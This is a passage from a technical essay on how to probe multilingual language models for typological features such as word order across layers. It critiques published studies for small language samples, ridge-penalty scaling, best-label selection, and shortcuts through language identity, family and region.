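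A small sample of languages also reduces the number of features. A probe cannot learn a distinction that its languages do not show, so researchers drop features with only one value in the sample. Choenni and Shutova began with the 192 WALS features and kept 25. Each of these had values for at least four of their 14 languages, varied among them, and took only values found among the languages XLM was trained on. The same problem can arise within the test groups of Verma and colleagues' cross-validation, because R² is undefined when all the true labels are the same. If 15 languages are divided into five groups of three and only four languages have a 1, at least one group contains only zeros and has no score. Verma and colleagues excluded undefined scores. A curve labelled "syntax" is therefore an average over the syntactic features that remained, and these may differ between studies that use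 different languages.

Languages with plenty of text are the easiest to study, which limits the conclusion. The eleven languages above all come from Eurasia. The WALS sample of 100 languages has 17 from Africa, 31 from the Americas and 7 from Australia, but many of these have little text online, and a model may have seen very little of them in training. Serikov and colleagues found that mBERT and XLM-R did worst on under-resourced languages outside the Indo-European family, and that most of the regularities in mBERT were typical of western European languages. Further testing would be needed to show that a rising curve for well-resourced languages also holds for languages the model has rarely seen.

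### Where to read the activations

Each transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward stages to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Information that layer 3 adds stays there unless a later layer removes or obscures it, so probe accuracy on the residual stream tends to change gradually across layers. Feed-forward neuron activations do not accumulate in this way, because each layer computes its own. If the neurons in layer 10 predict word order poorly, they may represent other information while the residual stream at that layer still contains word order.

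Verma and colleagues write in the main text that they probed feed-forward activations, but in the appendix on probing they refer to "hidden states", a term that usually means the residual stream. Readers need to know which they probed, since the two could produce different curves from the same model.

Researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, and some may capture their layer better than others, so the curve can bend without any corresponding change in the model. To count as associated with a language, an SAE feature had to be active in at least 98% of that language's examples and on at least 10% of its tokens. This rule favours features that are active in nearly every sentence of a language, whatever the sentence's structure, and such features are well suited to identifying the language.

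### From tokens to language vectors

Choenni and Shutova probed one vector per sentence, while Verma and colleagues probed one language vector per layer. The idea behind a language vector is that differences between sentences, such as topic, mostly cancel out, leaving what is constant in the language.

To test this idea, Choenni and Shutova averaged 10,000 sentence vectors for each language, subtracted that average from every sentence vector in the language, and ran their trained probes on the shifted vectors. Accuracy on the order of object and verb fell from 1.0 to 0.58 in mBERT and to 0.50 in XLM-R. The probes had relied almost entirely on the average position of each language's sentences, which is what a language vector records. The language vector is therefore an efficient summary for typological probing, but it also keeps everything else that is constant in a language, including its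 script and its most common words.

The number of sentences can affect the curve too. An average of 50 sentences is noisier than an average of 1,000, and the noise can vary by layer. If sentences of one language differ more from each other in the middle layers, small samples will create a dip in the scores there. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with half the sentences.

Serikov and colleagues used the marker at the start of each sentence instead of an average. Across all their grammatical categories, mBERT scored best at layer 5, inside the hump that Zheng and Liu found with the same marker.

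### Parallel or unmatched text

Verma and colleagues ran their models on FLORES+, a corpus with the same sentences translated into many languages. If the Hindi text were about cricket and the Japanese text about cooking, their language vectors would also differ in topic, and a probe could use that difference to score higher in layers that represent meaning clearly. Parallel text removes most of this problem, but translators may follow the word order of the original, so a language with flexible order could look more like the source language than it does in ordinary writing.

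Choenni and Shutova took random sentences from Tatoeba, an online collection, and removed any that were translations of each other across the training and test languages. Their probe worked on single sentences, so with translations it could have learned to recognise particular meanings that appeared again in the test. Parallel text avoids this problem when the sentences are pooled into one vector per language, because every language then has the same set of meanings. The right kind of text therefore depends on the pooling. The content of the sentences seems to have mattered little in Choenni and Shutova's design, since scores were similar when they probed for features of questions using only questions, about a tenth of the data.

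### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge a layer curve. The table compares two studies on each of them.

| Detail | Choenni and Shutova (2022) | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Database, version and feature set | WALS; 25 features listed by code | lang2vec; version and syntax set not named |
| Share of filled-in labels | None; languages without a value left out | Not stated |
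| Treatment of languages with mixed order | "No dominant order" as a separate class | Not discussed |
| Languages, with the number for each value | 14 languages listed, with their values | Number of probed languages not given |
| Features dropped, and why | Rules given | Features without variation dropped; number not given |
| Source of the activations | Hidden states of every layer | Feed-forward stage in the main text, "hidden states" in the appendix |
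| Pooling | Average over tokens, one vector per sentence | Average over tokens and sentences, one vector per language |
| Text and number of sentences | 10,000 Tatoeba sentences per language, translations removed | FLORES+, "train" split for probing but "dev" split elsewhere; number of sentences for probing not given |

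## Fitting a probe at every layer so that the scores can be compared

Reading a layer curve means comparing scores from different layers, such as layer 2 and layer 20. The comparison is fair only if the scores measure the same thing on the same scale, which is hard to ensure with a dozen or so languages. For example, if neurons become more active with depth, the curve can rise even when their activations contain no more information about grammar.

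### Information and ease of reading

Let H₁ and H₂ stand for the complete activations of two successive layers, all tokens included, and Y for a typological label such as OV or VO. A transformer computes each layer from the one below, so

I(H₂; Y) ≤ I(H₁; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces our uncertainty about the label. This is the data-processing inequality, the formal version of the point that a deeper layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the inequality to BERT and concluded, under a mild assumption, that its activations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. If probes measured information in this sense, no layer curve could rise.

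However, the inequality covers complete activations, and researchers usually probe averages. Suppose a neuron takes the values −1 and 1 on two Hindi tokens and 0 on two English tokens, so both languages average 0. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, the Hindi tokens become 0 and 1 and average 0.5, while English stays at 0. The average now separates the two languages, although the full activations already did in the earlier layer. The inequality also does not cover a single token's vector, which gains information from other tokens through attention, or feed-forward neurons, which the model computes from the residual stream rather than from the neurons one layer down.

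Typological labels further limit the comparison because they are the same for every sentence of a language. If a layer's activations identify the language, they also determine its word order, its sound system and every other language-level label. Kim and Lee, in *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, report that signals about the language become readable immediately after the embedding layer. From then on, there is little or no information about these labels left to gain, but the labels can still become easier for a particular probe to read.

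Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear regressions, and define the usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average log loss that a predictor in V can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest it can reach without X. Usable information is the difference between the two. "A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" gives the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and a deeper layer could do the same for word order. For linear regression, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the label, so an R² curve shows how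 much information linear predictors can use at each layer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) likewise shows that processing can increase information once the definition accounts for what an agent has learned from limited data. This definition suits typological probing, where the data may be 15 languages. Knowing that a text is Hindi settles its word order only for someone who already knows that Hindi is an OV language. A probe trained without Hindi must rely on where Hindi lies relative to other languages, so its score on Hindi depends on whether the layer arranges languages so that a rule learned from some works for others.

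The score therefore depends on both the layer and the probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) found that trends across layers can also depend on the measure. In ELMo and RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that a probe could read fell gradually across the layers. When the measure counted only what the input layer could not already explain, that information stayed readable much deeper into both models. The trends for the other properties did not change.

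### The regression behind the rising curve

Verma and colleagues used about the smallest probe possible. For each unit and each label, they fitted

y = βx + ε

across languages, where x is the unit's average activation in a language, y is that language's label, β is the slope and ε is the error. Ridge regression chooses the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors plus λβ², and they set the penalty λ to 1.0. They averaged R² over the five test folds of languages. For each unit, they then took the highest R² within a group of labels, such as syntax. A point on the curve is the average of these highest values over the units of a layer. Since the maximum runs over labels, a group with more labels has more chances of a high score, whereas extra neurons in a layer only add terms to the average.

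The equation in their appendix has no intercept, the constant that lets a regression line pass somewhere other than the origin, and the appendix does not mention rescaling the activations. Both omissions could affect the scores. Without an intercept, a unit whose activation is close to 0 in every language gives a predicted label close to 0 for all of them. R² is then about −1 if half of the languages have the label 1, and about −0.2 if two of 12 do, so the highest score within a group would tend to come from rare labels. The examples below assume that the regression had an intercept, which is the more favourable assumption, and that it used unscaled activations.

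### How activation size changes the score

In a sample of 12 languages, six of them OV, suppose a neuron's average activation has a correlation of r = 0.8 with the OV label. If the activation has a standard deviation of 1 across the languages, the best-fitting slope is 0.4 and the ridge penalty on it is only 0.16. If the neuron follows the same pattern at a tenth of the size, the slope has to be 4 to make the same predictions, and the penalty on it is 16. Without the slope, the squared errors add up to only 3, so ridge regression gives a slope of about 0.43 instead and predicts almost the same value for every language.

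In general, ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares slope by

k = ns² / (ns² + λ)

where n is the number of languages and s is the standard deviation of the unit's activation across them. If we score the regression on the languages it was fitted to, R² becomes

R² = r²(2k − k²)

With n = 12, r = 0.8 and λ = 1, the neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.13 and the neuron with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.64, even though both have the same relation to word order. A fixed penalty can therefore make scores rise with depth if activations vary more across languages in deeper layers.

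Activations grow with depth, at least in the residual stream. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that most units there started small and grew progressively. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the length (norm) of the residual-stream vector grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B.

The table applies these three factors to the neuron above, on the assumption that its variation across languages grows in step with the norm.

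| Growth | Model with that growth | Standard deviation | k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1.5-fold | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.3-fold | GPT-2 small | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 4.4-fold | Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Activations grow less in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models whose curves Verma and colleagues plotted, than in GPT-2 small or Qwen3-8B. If activations in the other plotted model, a small Llama, grow as much as those in GPT-2 small or Qwen3-8B, its curve should rise more steeply than Gemma's. That would fit their finding that the gap between the two models' neuron scores narrowed sharply with depth. This support is weak because Llama's growth is assumed, the growth figures describe the residual stream and not feed-forward neurons, and a vector can grow longer without varying more between languages.

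Norms can also grow abruptly. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that in Qwen3 models of several sizes, norms stayed fairly level for three-quarters of the layers and then increased sharply. The activations of that study's reasoning-related SAE features followed the same pattern. With a fixed penalty, such a late jump would produce a curve that stays low for most of the network and climbs at the end, which is how Verma and colleagues describe phonology in Llama's SAE features.

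Activation size could explain the overall rise in scores, but not the order in which the groups of labels appear. The factor k depends on the unit and not on the label, so it lowers a unit's scores for genealogy, syntax and phonology by the same proportion. Small early activations might hide all three groups, but they would not hide phonology while leaving genealogy readable.

Two studies found that rescaling hidden states makes hardly any difference to probe performance. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), linear probes did almost as well on hidden states rescaled to unit length as on raw ones, and probes given only the norm performed close to chance. *LLM Microscope* (2025) standardised each dimension of the hidden states and reported virtually identical performance. But both trained their probes on individual examples, whereas Verma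 and colleagues had one data point per language. By the formula for k, with 4,000 data points instead of 12, even the neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 has k = 0.98, so the penalty hardly affects it. These studies therefore do not show that rescaling makes little difference in a regression on 12 languages.

Activation size may have contributed to the rise in Llama and Gemma. Researchers can easily test this by standardising each unit at each layer, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training languages only. Every unit then has s = 1, and k is the same at every layer. If the curve still rises, activation size is not the reason.

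Another option is to rescale each vector to unit length. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) did this in one part of a study of arithmetic, because the norm of the residual stream varies widely. Rescaling can go wrong in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found maximum activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and traced the larger values to a few outlier dimensions. If one such dimension dominates a vector's length, dividing by that length would shrink all the other activations to almost nothing, and a fixed penalty would then suppress them. Standardising each unit separately avoids this, but a neuron whose averages barely differ between languages then counts as much as one that varies widely, so noise in nearly silent neurons gets the same weight as real variation.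 Reporting both the raw and the standardised curves would show how much the choice matters.

When a probe uses a whole layer at once, researchers should also choose the penalty separately at each layer. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) did this when using ridge regression to predict 58 properties of English words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from every layer of ten models. It used nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty by cross-validating within the training data, without using the outer test data. The chosen penalties lay between 1,000 and 10,000, far above the 1.0 that suits a single small regression. In the decoders, less than 1% of the best-scoring layers were in the last fifth of the network. Ridge scores are therefore not automatically higher in deep layers when the penalty is tuned and the data are plentiful, although properties of words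 may behave differently from properties of languages.

### Picking the best label from a group

For every unit, Verma and colleagues kept the highest R² in each group of labels. The highest of many scores is high even when none of the labels is related to the unit. If a unit's average activations across 15 languages are pure noise, the median R² on the fitted languages is 0.04 for a single label, but the median best score is 0.23 among ten independent labels, 0.33 among 28 and 0.44 among 103. Averaging over the units of a layer does not remove this inflation, because it affects every unit's best score.

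The largest of these groups is a realistic size, since the filled-in syntax table of Littell and colleagues works out at 103 labels per language. Verma and colleagues do not give their group sizes, but they probably used fewer labels because they removed those that did not vary among their languages. The effective number is smaller still because many labels overlap, such as those for SVO order and for subject before verb. Even so, a group with many labels has a higher floor than a group with few, so a syntax curve above a phonology curve does not show that syntax is easier to read.

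Adding languages lowers the floor quickly. With 60 languages instead of 15, the median best score falls from 0.33 to 0.08 among 28 labels and from 0.44 to 0.12 among 103 labels.

Choosing the best label adds about the same amount to the score at every layer, so it cannot make a curve rise by itself, but it can in combination with the ridge penalty. Suppose there are 15 languages, 103 random labels, noise in every unit, and activations whose standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 1 with depth. The penalty lowers the best score from 0.44 to 0.11 in the early layers and has almost no effect in the deep ones. The curve therefore climbs from 0.11 to 0.44 even though the activations contain no information about syntax.

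These figures are for scores on the languages used to fit the probe. Verma and colleagues scored held-out languages, where noise scores much lower, so the effect on their curves should be smaller. Some of the effect remains because they chose the best label by the same held-out scores that they reported. A simulation with their folds and random labels would show how much of such a rise remains. It is cleaner to choose the label on the training languages and score only that label on the test languages. Researchers can instead average over all labels in a group or plot one curve for each.

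Even without any selection, the same R² can mean different things for different labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments on small transformers trained on a statistical task, a change in the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, and the probe recovered 82% of the range between floor and ceiling, up from 78%, so the drop reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation. For a single label and a fixed set of languages, the floor and ceiling come from the text and are the same at every layer, so normalising by them would stretch or shift the curve without changing its shape. Garg's method is more useful for comparing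 syntax with phonology, or one set of languages with another.

### Test folds without variation

With 15 languages in five folds of three, a label that only four languages have will not vary in at least one test fold, so R² is undefined there. If five languages have the label, every fold can include one of them, but this happens in only 8% of random divisions. Even when seven languages have the label, the most even split possible, 62% of random divisions leave at least one fold without variation.

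Ancestry labels are affected most, because most branches have few members in a small sample. Of the eleven languages that Verma and colleagues list for their romanization experiment, eight are Indo-European. Only three have a 0 for that label, which is too few to put one in each of five folds. The next largest branch, Indic, has four members, so no ancestry label could have a defined score in all five folds. Since Verma and colleagues do report a curve for genealogy, they must have probed more languages than these or averaged only over the folds where a score existed.

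A fold of three languages also distorts the scores that do exist, because R² compares the probe with a baseline that predicts the average of the test languages, which the probe does not know. Suppose that seven of 15 languages have a given label, and that the five folds contain one, one, one, two and two of those seven. A probe that learned nothing and only predicted the average of its training languages would get an average R² of −0.19, so zero is not chance level. Tikhomirova and Wulff, who had thousands of words, got scores between −0.58 and −0.01 when they shuffled the target values.

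Researchers can solve most of this by collecting the predictions for all 15 languages, each from a probe that was not trained on that language, and calculating one R² from them. This score is defined for every label that varies in the sample, and the probe that learned nothing gets −0.06. They should also use the same folds at every layer. Otherwise, different labels would drop out of the average at each layer, which alone could change the curve.

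### Linear and nonlinear probes

Hewitt and Liang compared probes of different sizes on ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%. On the control task, in which each word had a random tag, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap in accuracy between the two tasks, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. When the hidden layer was cut to ten units, the network's selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its tagging accuracy was 97.2%.

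The choice between accuracy and selectivity also changed which layer scored higher. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to recognise individual words, which helps on both tasks.

Li and Subramani fitted both kinds of probe at every layer of 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes were more selective at all depths. Inflection stayed readable at every depth, with linear accuracy above 90% at most depths in five of the six languages, while accuracy for the dictionary form fell with depth. In Kim and Lee's study, the two kinds of probe differed by at most half a point on average in five of six multilingual models. A linear probe therefore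 loses little on properties like these.

However, these studies had many examples, and a linear probe has a lot of capacity relative to the data when each example is a language. With 15 language vectors and no penalty, a linear probe on all 768 of mBERT's activations can fit any labelling of the languages exactly, even a random one. Its score on the training languages is therefore uninformative, and its score on new languages depends heavily on the penalty. The one-unit probe that Verma and colleagues used has far less capacity, but searching through 103 labels for the best one restores some of that capacity.

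A one-unit probe also misses information that the model spreads over several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a word-order signal and a large unrelated component that varies across languages, and another neuron's activation is that component alone. Neither neuron predicts word order well, but the difference between the two predicts it perfectly. If a later layer computes that difference and stores it in a single neuron, the one-unit curve rises sharply at that layer, even though a linear probe on all the neurons would have found word order in both layers.

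Fitting several kinds of probe to the same activations is more informative than choosing one. If scores from single-unit probes rise with depth while those from a linear probe on the whole layer stay flat, the model is concentrating an already linearly decodable signal in individual units. If the whole-layer linear probe's scores rise while those of a small nonlinear probe stay flat, the signal is becoming linearly decodable. Neither pattern would show that the model works out a language's word order only in its deeper layers. With so few languages, the nonlinear probe needs a very small hidden layer and strong regularization, and its curve will still be noisy.

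### Uncertainty on a curve

Verma and colleagues plot one average for each layer and group of labels without an interval, which matters because the sample is small. For a single unit and label with r = 0.8 across 12 languages, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for r² from about 0.17 to 0.89. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the curve for one unit could therefore be weak evidence that the layers differ.

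Repeating the cross-validation does not solve the problem. Tikhomirova and Wulff ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, drawing 4,000 words from a larger set each time, and averaged the 50 results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one division of the data. But with 15 languages, ten repetitions reshuffle the same 15 data points, so they measure how much the score depends on the division into folds, not how much it would change with other languages.

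Resampling the languages gives a better interval. Researchers draw 15 languages at random with replacement from their 15 and rerun the entire analysis at every layer, including standardisation and the choices of penalty and best label. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and plot the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves. All copies of a language must go into the same fold, because otherwise the probe would be trained on its test language. Drawing whole families is safer, since related languages are not independent, but it requires a sample with more than a handful of families.

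Separate intervals for each layer are a poor guide to whether accessibility rises with depth, because that claim is about the difference between layers. The scores at layer 4 and layer 20 come from the same languages, so an unusual sample of languages tends to move both in the same direction. In each resample, researchers should subtract the early score from the late one, then examine the spread of these differences. The difference can be positive in nearly every resample even when the two layers' intervals are wide and overlap.

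With very few languages, a simpler check is to leave out one at a time and redraw the curve. If the rise disappears without Japanese, it depends on that one language.

The peak of a curve is especially unstable, because on a nearly flat curve a small change in the sample can move it by many layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also calculated a centre of mass, which is the average layer position with each layer weighted by how far its score exceeds the lowest on the curve. With word vectors averaged over many contexts, the order in which properties appeared by this measure was similar across all ten models. Applying the same measure to genealogy, syntax and phonology over resampled languages would test whether phonology really becomes readable later than genealogy.

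## Keeping language identity, family and region from giving the answer

If the training data contained Hindi, a probe can label Hindi as OV by recognising the language. If it did not, the probe can use Hindi's resemblance to a relative such as Marathi, or to a neighbouring language, since languages in contact tend to share grammar as well as words. Which of these shortcuts are available depends on how the researcher divides the languages into training and test sets.

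### The language is readable at almost every layer

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee trained linear probes to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart from the vector of each sentence's final token. They normalised the activations first, so layers with larger activations had no advantage. Before the first layer, where the final token's vector depends only on that token, often a full stop, accuracy was close to the 20% expected by chance. After one layer, it was between 92.8% and 99.8%, depending on the model.

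Kim and Lee write that accuracy exceeds 90% in all six models at every layer after the embeddings. Their averages across layers support this for five models (92.9% to 96.2%) but not for GPT-OSS-20B, which averages 85.5% because its probes often failed to identify Chinese. Distinguishing five well-documented languages is also an easy test, and separating Danish from Norwegian would probably be harder. Still, a linear probe can identify the language almost everywhere in these models.

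Language identity confounds any study that puts sentences from the same language in both the training and the test set. If the language of 95% of the sentences can be identified from their activations, a probe can label at least 95% of them correctly for any typological feature. It could do equally well on a label unrelated to grammar, such as whether the language's English name has an even number of letters.

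The resulting layer curve would follow the curve for language identification. In Kim and Lee's models, it would start near chance, jump at the first layer and stay high, which could be mistaken for evidence that the first layer identifies a language's grammar. In a model whose languages separate more gradually, the same flawed study would produce a gradual rise.

### Seven pairs of related languages

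Choenni and Shutova tested their probes only on languages absent from the training set, so a probe could not identify a test language and recall its typological value from training. However, they paired each test language with a close relative in the training set so that both sets would contain similar typological values. A probe can therefore still score well by treating each test language as its relative.

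The baseline scores show how little is needed to predict some of the features. For the order of object and verb, always answering VO scores 0.462, because Marathi is the only OV language among the seven test languages. Three other word-order features have exactly the same baseline, so they also split the test languages six to one, and Marathi is again the exception each time. In training, the exception is Hindi. Because the four sets of labels are identical, mBERT's four scores of 1.0 are a single result, which is that its top layer separates Hindi and Marathi from twelve European languages. The Devanagari script, ancestry or region would separate them just as well.

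Two more word-order features have a similar weakness. For the order of adjective and noun, the baseline of 0.416 is what a five-to-two split gives. The two languages in the minority are Spanish and French, where adjectives usually follow the noun, as they do in Portuguese and Italian in the training set. This label therefore separates the Romance languages from the others. The last feature combines adjective order with the order of object and verb, so it adds no new division.

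| Word-order feature | Baseline macro-F1 | Split of the test languages | Languages set apart | mBERT macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object and verb | 0.462 | 6–1 | Marathi | 1.0 |
| Object and verb | 0.462 | 6–1 | Marathi | 1.0 |
| Adposition and noun phrase | 0.462 | 6–1 | Marathi | 1.0 |
| Object–verb order combined with adposition order | 0.462 | 6–1 | Marathi | 1.0 |
| Adjective and noun | 0.416 | 5–2 | Spanish and French | 0.999 |
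| Object–verb order combined with adjective order | 0.243 | 4–2–1 | Spanish and French; Marathi | 0.996 |

These six features make up more than half of the 11 on which mBERT scored above 0.99. A probe that could only distinguish Indic, Romance and other languages would score perfectly on all six.

To learn whether the probe does something like this, we need a feature on which relatives differ, such as negation. French puts *pas* after the verb, while Italian puts *non* before it. Marathi usually has its negative word after the verb and Hindi before it. Swedish and Danish both put theirs after the verb in simple sentences. If the probe gave each test language the value of its paired relative, it would be right about Swedish and wrong about French and Marathi. The class without postverbal negation would have an F1 of 0.8 and the other class 0.5, for a macro-F1 of 0.65. On the feature for postverbal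 negation, Choenni and Shutova report a macro-F1 of 0.644 for mBERT and 0.650 for XLM-R. Accuracy was 0.3% for French and 0% for Marathi in mBERT, and 0% for both in XLM-R.

Choenni and Shutova's results show the same all-or-nothing pattern in accuracy for single languages. They break down 14 of their features by language, giving 79 feature–language combinations for mBERT. The probe was right for more than 80% of sentences in 57 combinations and for fewer than 12% in 21. The remaining one, French on subject–verb order, was at 70%. They take these extremes as a further sign that the probe relies on what is constant in a language, but that constant could be the language's resemblance to a related language.

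### Does the probe merely recognise relatives?

Choenni and Shutova gave two answers to this objection. The first is that the probes' successes and failures do not consistently follow whether the paired languages share a feature value. Bulgarian and Macedonian have the same value for several features, but the probes on LASER and XLM fail on Bulgarian for some of them. Some probes also succeed when the paired languages differ. The examples are Spanish on the position of question particles (LASER), French on the form of negative commands (XLM) and French on the order of subject and verb (LASER and mBERT).

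The Bulgarian failures show that the probe is not a simple table of pairs. But all the successes involve Spanish or French, each of which has a second Romance relative in the training set. When French differs from Italian, the probe can still copy from Portuguese. The examples are therefore evidence against copying from the one paired language, but not against copying from the wider family.

Their second answer is an experiment on XLM. For each test language, they removed its paired relative from the training set, put German in its place and retrained the probes. They counted how many of the tasks that had worked before still worked.

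| Test language | Relative removed | Tasks that still worked | Other languages of the same branch in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Italian | 7 of 7 | Portuguese |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 11 of 12 | Italian |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 6 of 7 | Czech, Macedonian |
| Bulgarian | Macedonian | 5 of 6 | Russian, Czech |
| Polish | Czech | 10 of 15 | Russian, Macedonian |
| Swedish | Danish | 9 of 13 | German |
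| Marathi | Hindi | 0 of 3 | None |

For the six European languages, 48 of 60 tasks still worked, with average accuracies of at least 85%. Choenni and Shutova read this as confirmation that the probe can mostly do without a similar language, but the last column suggests that it may need one from the same branch. Every European test language kept at least one relative from its own branch, and Swedish gained one, because German is Germanic. Only Marathi lost its whole branch, and none of its tasks still worked.

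Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the experiment cannot be informative for the order of object and verb. Without Hindi, the training set has no OV language, since the atlas lists German as having no dominant order. The probe then has no example of the correct answer, so it would fail on Marathi however clearly XLM represented word order. These 14 languages cannot be used to test whether a probe trained on one OV language recognises an unrelated one.

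XLM's training data included Hindi but no Marathi, so the model can't have learned Marathi word order from Marathi text. Yet its probe scored 0.939 on the order of object and verb, which would have been impossible if it had got Marathi wrong. XLM could have inferred the order from the test sentences themselves, but the resemblance of written Marathi to written Hindi is a simpler explanation.

### Holding out one language at a time

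Many studies hold out one language at a time and train the probe on all the others. Yu, He and Sagae (2021), in *Language Embeddings for Typology and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, did this with 29 languages. They trained a network to put shuffled sentences back in order. During training, the network also learned 50 parameters for each language, called a language embedding. A language vector, by contrast, is not a learned parameter. They then trained linear classifiers to predict WALS features from the embeddings of 28 languages and tested them on the remaining one.

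Of the 29 languages, eight are Slavic, six Romance and six Germanic. When Ukrainian is the test language, the training set still contains Russian, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovene, Croatian and Bulgarian. Only Greek, Hungarian, Indonesian, Turkish and Vietnamese have no close relative in the sample, so for the other 24 test languages a classifier could do well by copying feature values from languages in the same branch. Yu and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing and with the most common value of each feature, but neither comparison shows how accurate copying alone would be.

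Testing on groups of languages leaves the same gap if the groups ignore ancestry. If Verma and colleagues divided the eleven languages of their romanization experiment evenly among their five test groups, no group had more than three languages. When Hindi was tested, the training set would therefore have included at least one of the other three Indic languages, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu.

### Leaving out family, region and contact

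The strictest published split is in Östling and Kurfalı's *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations* (2023). They trained several kinds of neural network on Bible translations in 1,295 languages, and each network learned an embedding of 100 numbers for every translation. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict typological features from the embeddings.

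For each test language, they removed from the training set every language in the same family, according to Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and every language in the same one of six large regions, such as Eurasia or South America. They also removed languages that may have had long-distance contact with the test language, according to a dataset of speech sounds that languages have borrowed from each other. This last step removes languages such as English and Arabic, which have influenced languages far outside their own regions.

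A classifier that predicts the word order of Hindi must therefore be trained on languages such as Yoruba, Quechua and one from New Guinea, and not on Marathi, English or Japanese. In *Neural models as typologists*, Östling describes the aim as a world of simulated isolates, meaning languages treated as if they had no known relatives. Good embeddings should allow the right prediction for a newly discovered isolate.

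Large families can also distort results for test languages outside them. Suppose two large families happen to share OV order and also have similar embeddings, for instance because of chance similarities in vocabulary. A classifier trained on hundreds of languages from one family would then do very well on the other. To prevent this, Östling and Kurfalı drew one test language at random from each family and, for each test language, one training language from every family that the three conditions allowed. They repeated this procedure 401 times, each time also running it with shuffled labels to estimate chance scores. Their main measure is a macro-F1 that weights all families equally, so Indo-European counts no more than a family with one member.

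All 14 languages in Choenni and Shutova's study are Indo-European, so removing the test language's family from the training data would leave the probe with nothing to learn from.

### What survived the stricter split

Östling and Kurfalı examined 12 sets of embeddings, including three from earlier studies and two that they built purely from word lists. Only one set, from a word-level language model, clearly did well at predicting the order of object and verb. A classifier using it reached an F1 of 0.896, about as good as the 0.880 from a method designed for the purpose, which aligned the translations word by word with parsed texts in other languages and counted how often objects preceded verbs. The same embeddings also predicted whether a language uses prepositions or postpositions (0.866) and, less well, the order of numeral and noun (0.684, or 0.763 with more training labels).

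The word-level model may succeed because of its design. It represents each word by its position in a meaning space that all the languages share, and learns to predict the position of the next word. Since words with the same meaning have similar positions in every language, the language embedding is most useful if it describes how a language arranges its words.

When the classifier and the alignment method agreed on the order of object and verb, their shared answer matched the databases with an F1 of 0.980. They jointly contradicted the database in five languages. Where Östling and Kurfalı could check a grammar or a count, the language turned out to have flexible word order, so the database's single label was doubtful. For example, the database labels Yine, a language of Peru, as OV, but according to a grammar of the language, clauses that begin with the verb are somewhat more common.

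The embeddings predicted other features poorly, such as the order of adjective and noun (0.639) and of relative clause and noun (0.648), although the alignment method recovered both from the same Bible text with scores of about 0.85. The text therefore contained the information, but the embeddings did not encode it in a form the classifier could use. Most sets of embeddings did no better than with random labels, including some in which earlier studies had reported finding syntax, morphology and phonology. Östling and Kurfalı could not determine exactly why their results differ from those of the earlier studies, which had also taken some precautions.

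They also tried an ordinary split, which leaves relatives of the test languages in the training set. Scores rose sharply for the embeddings made from word lists. These embeddings record only how similar two languages' basic words are, not syntax, so their success on word order must have come from ancestry and contact. Scores for the embeddings from character-level language models rose similarly. Scores for those from the word-level model hardly changed, as one would expect if they encode word order itself.

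A strict split does not remove every shortcut, because features also correlate across unrelated languages. Two of the networks were trained only to turn one form of a word into another, such as *annotate* into *annotating*, and not on sentences. Classifiers using their embeddings still scored around 0.7 on the order of object and verb. Östling and Kurfalı compared the classifiers' predictions with every other feature for which they had labels. The noun-form classifier's predictions matched whether a language uses prefixes or suffixes better than they matched word order, by 0.19 in F1. OV languages tend to use suffixes, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect suffixes from the word-order labels.

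Researchers can run the same check on a transformer at every layer. If a probe trained on object–verb order predicts postpositions better than it predicts object–verb order, its curve across layers describes postpositions. But the check can only cover features that someone has recorded.

### Applying the rule to transformers

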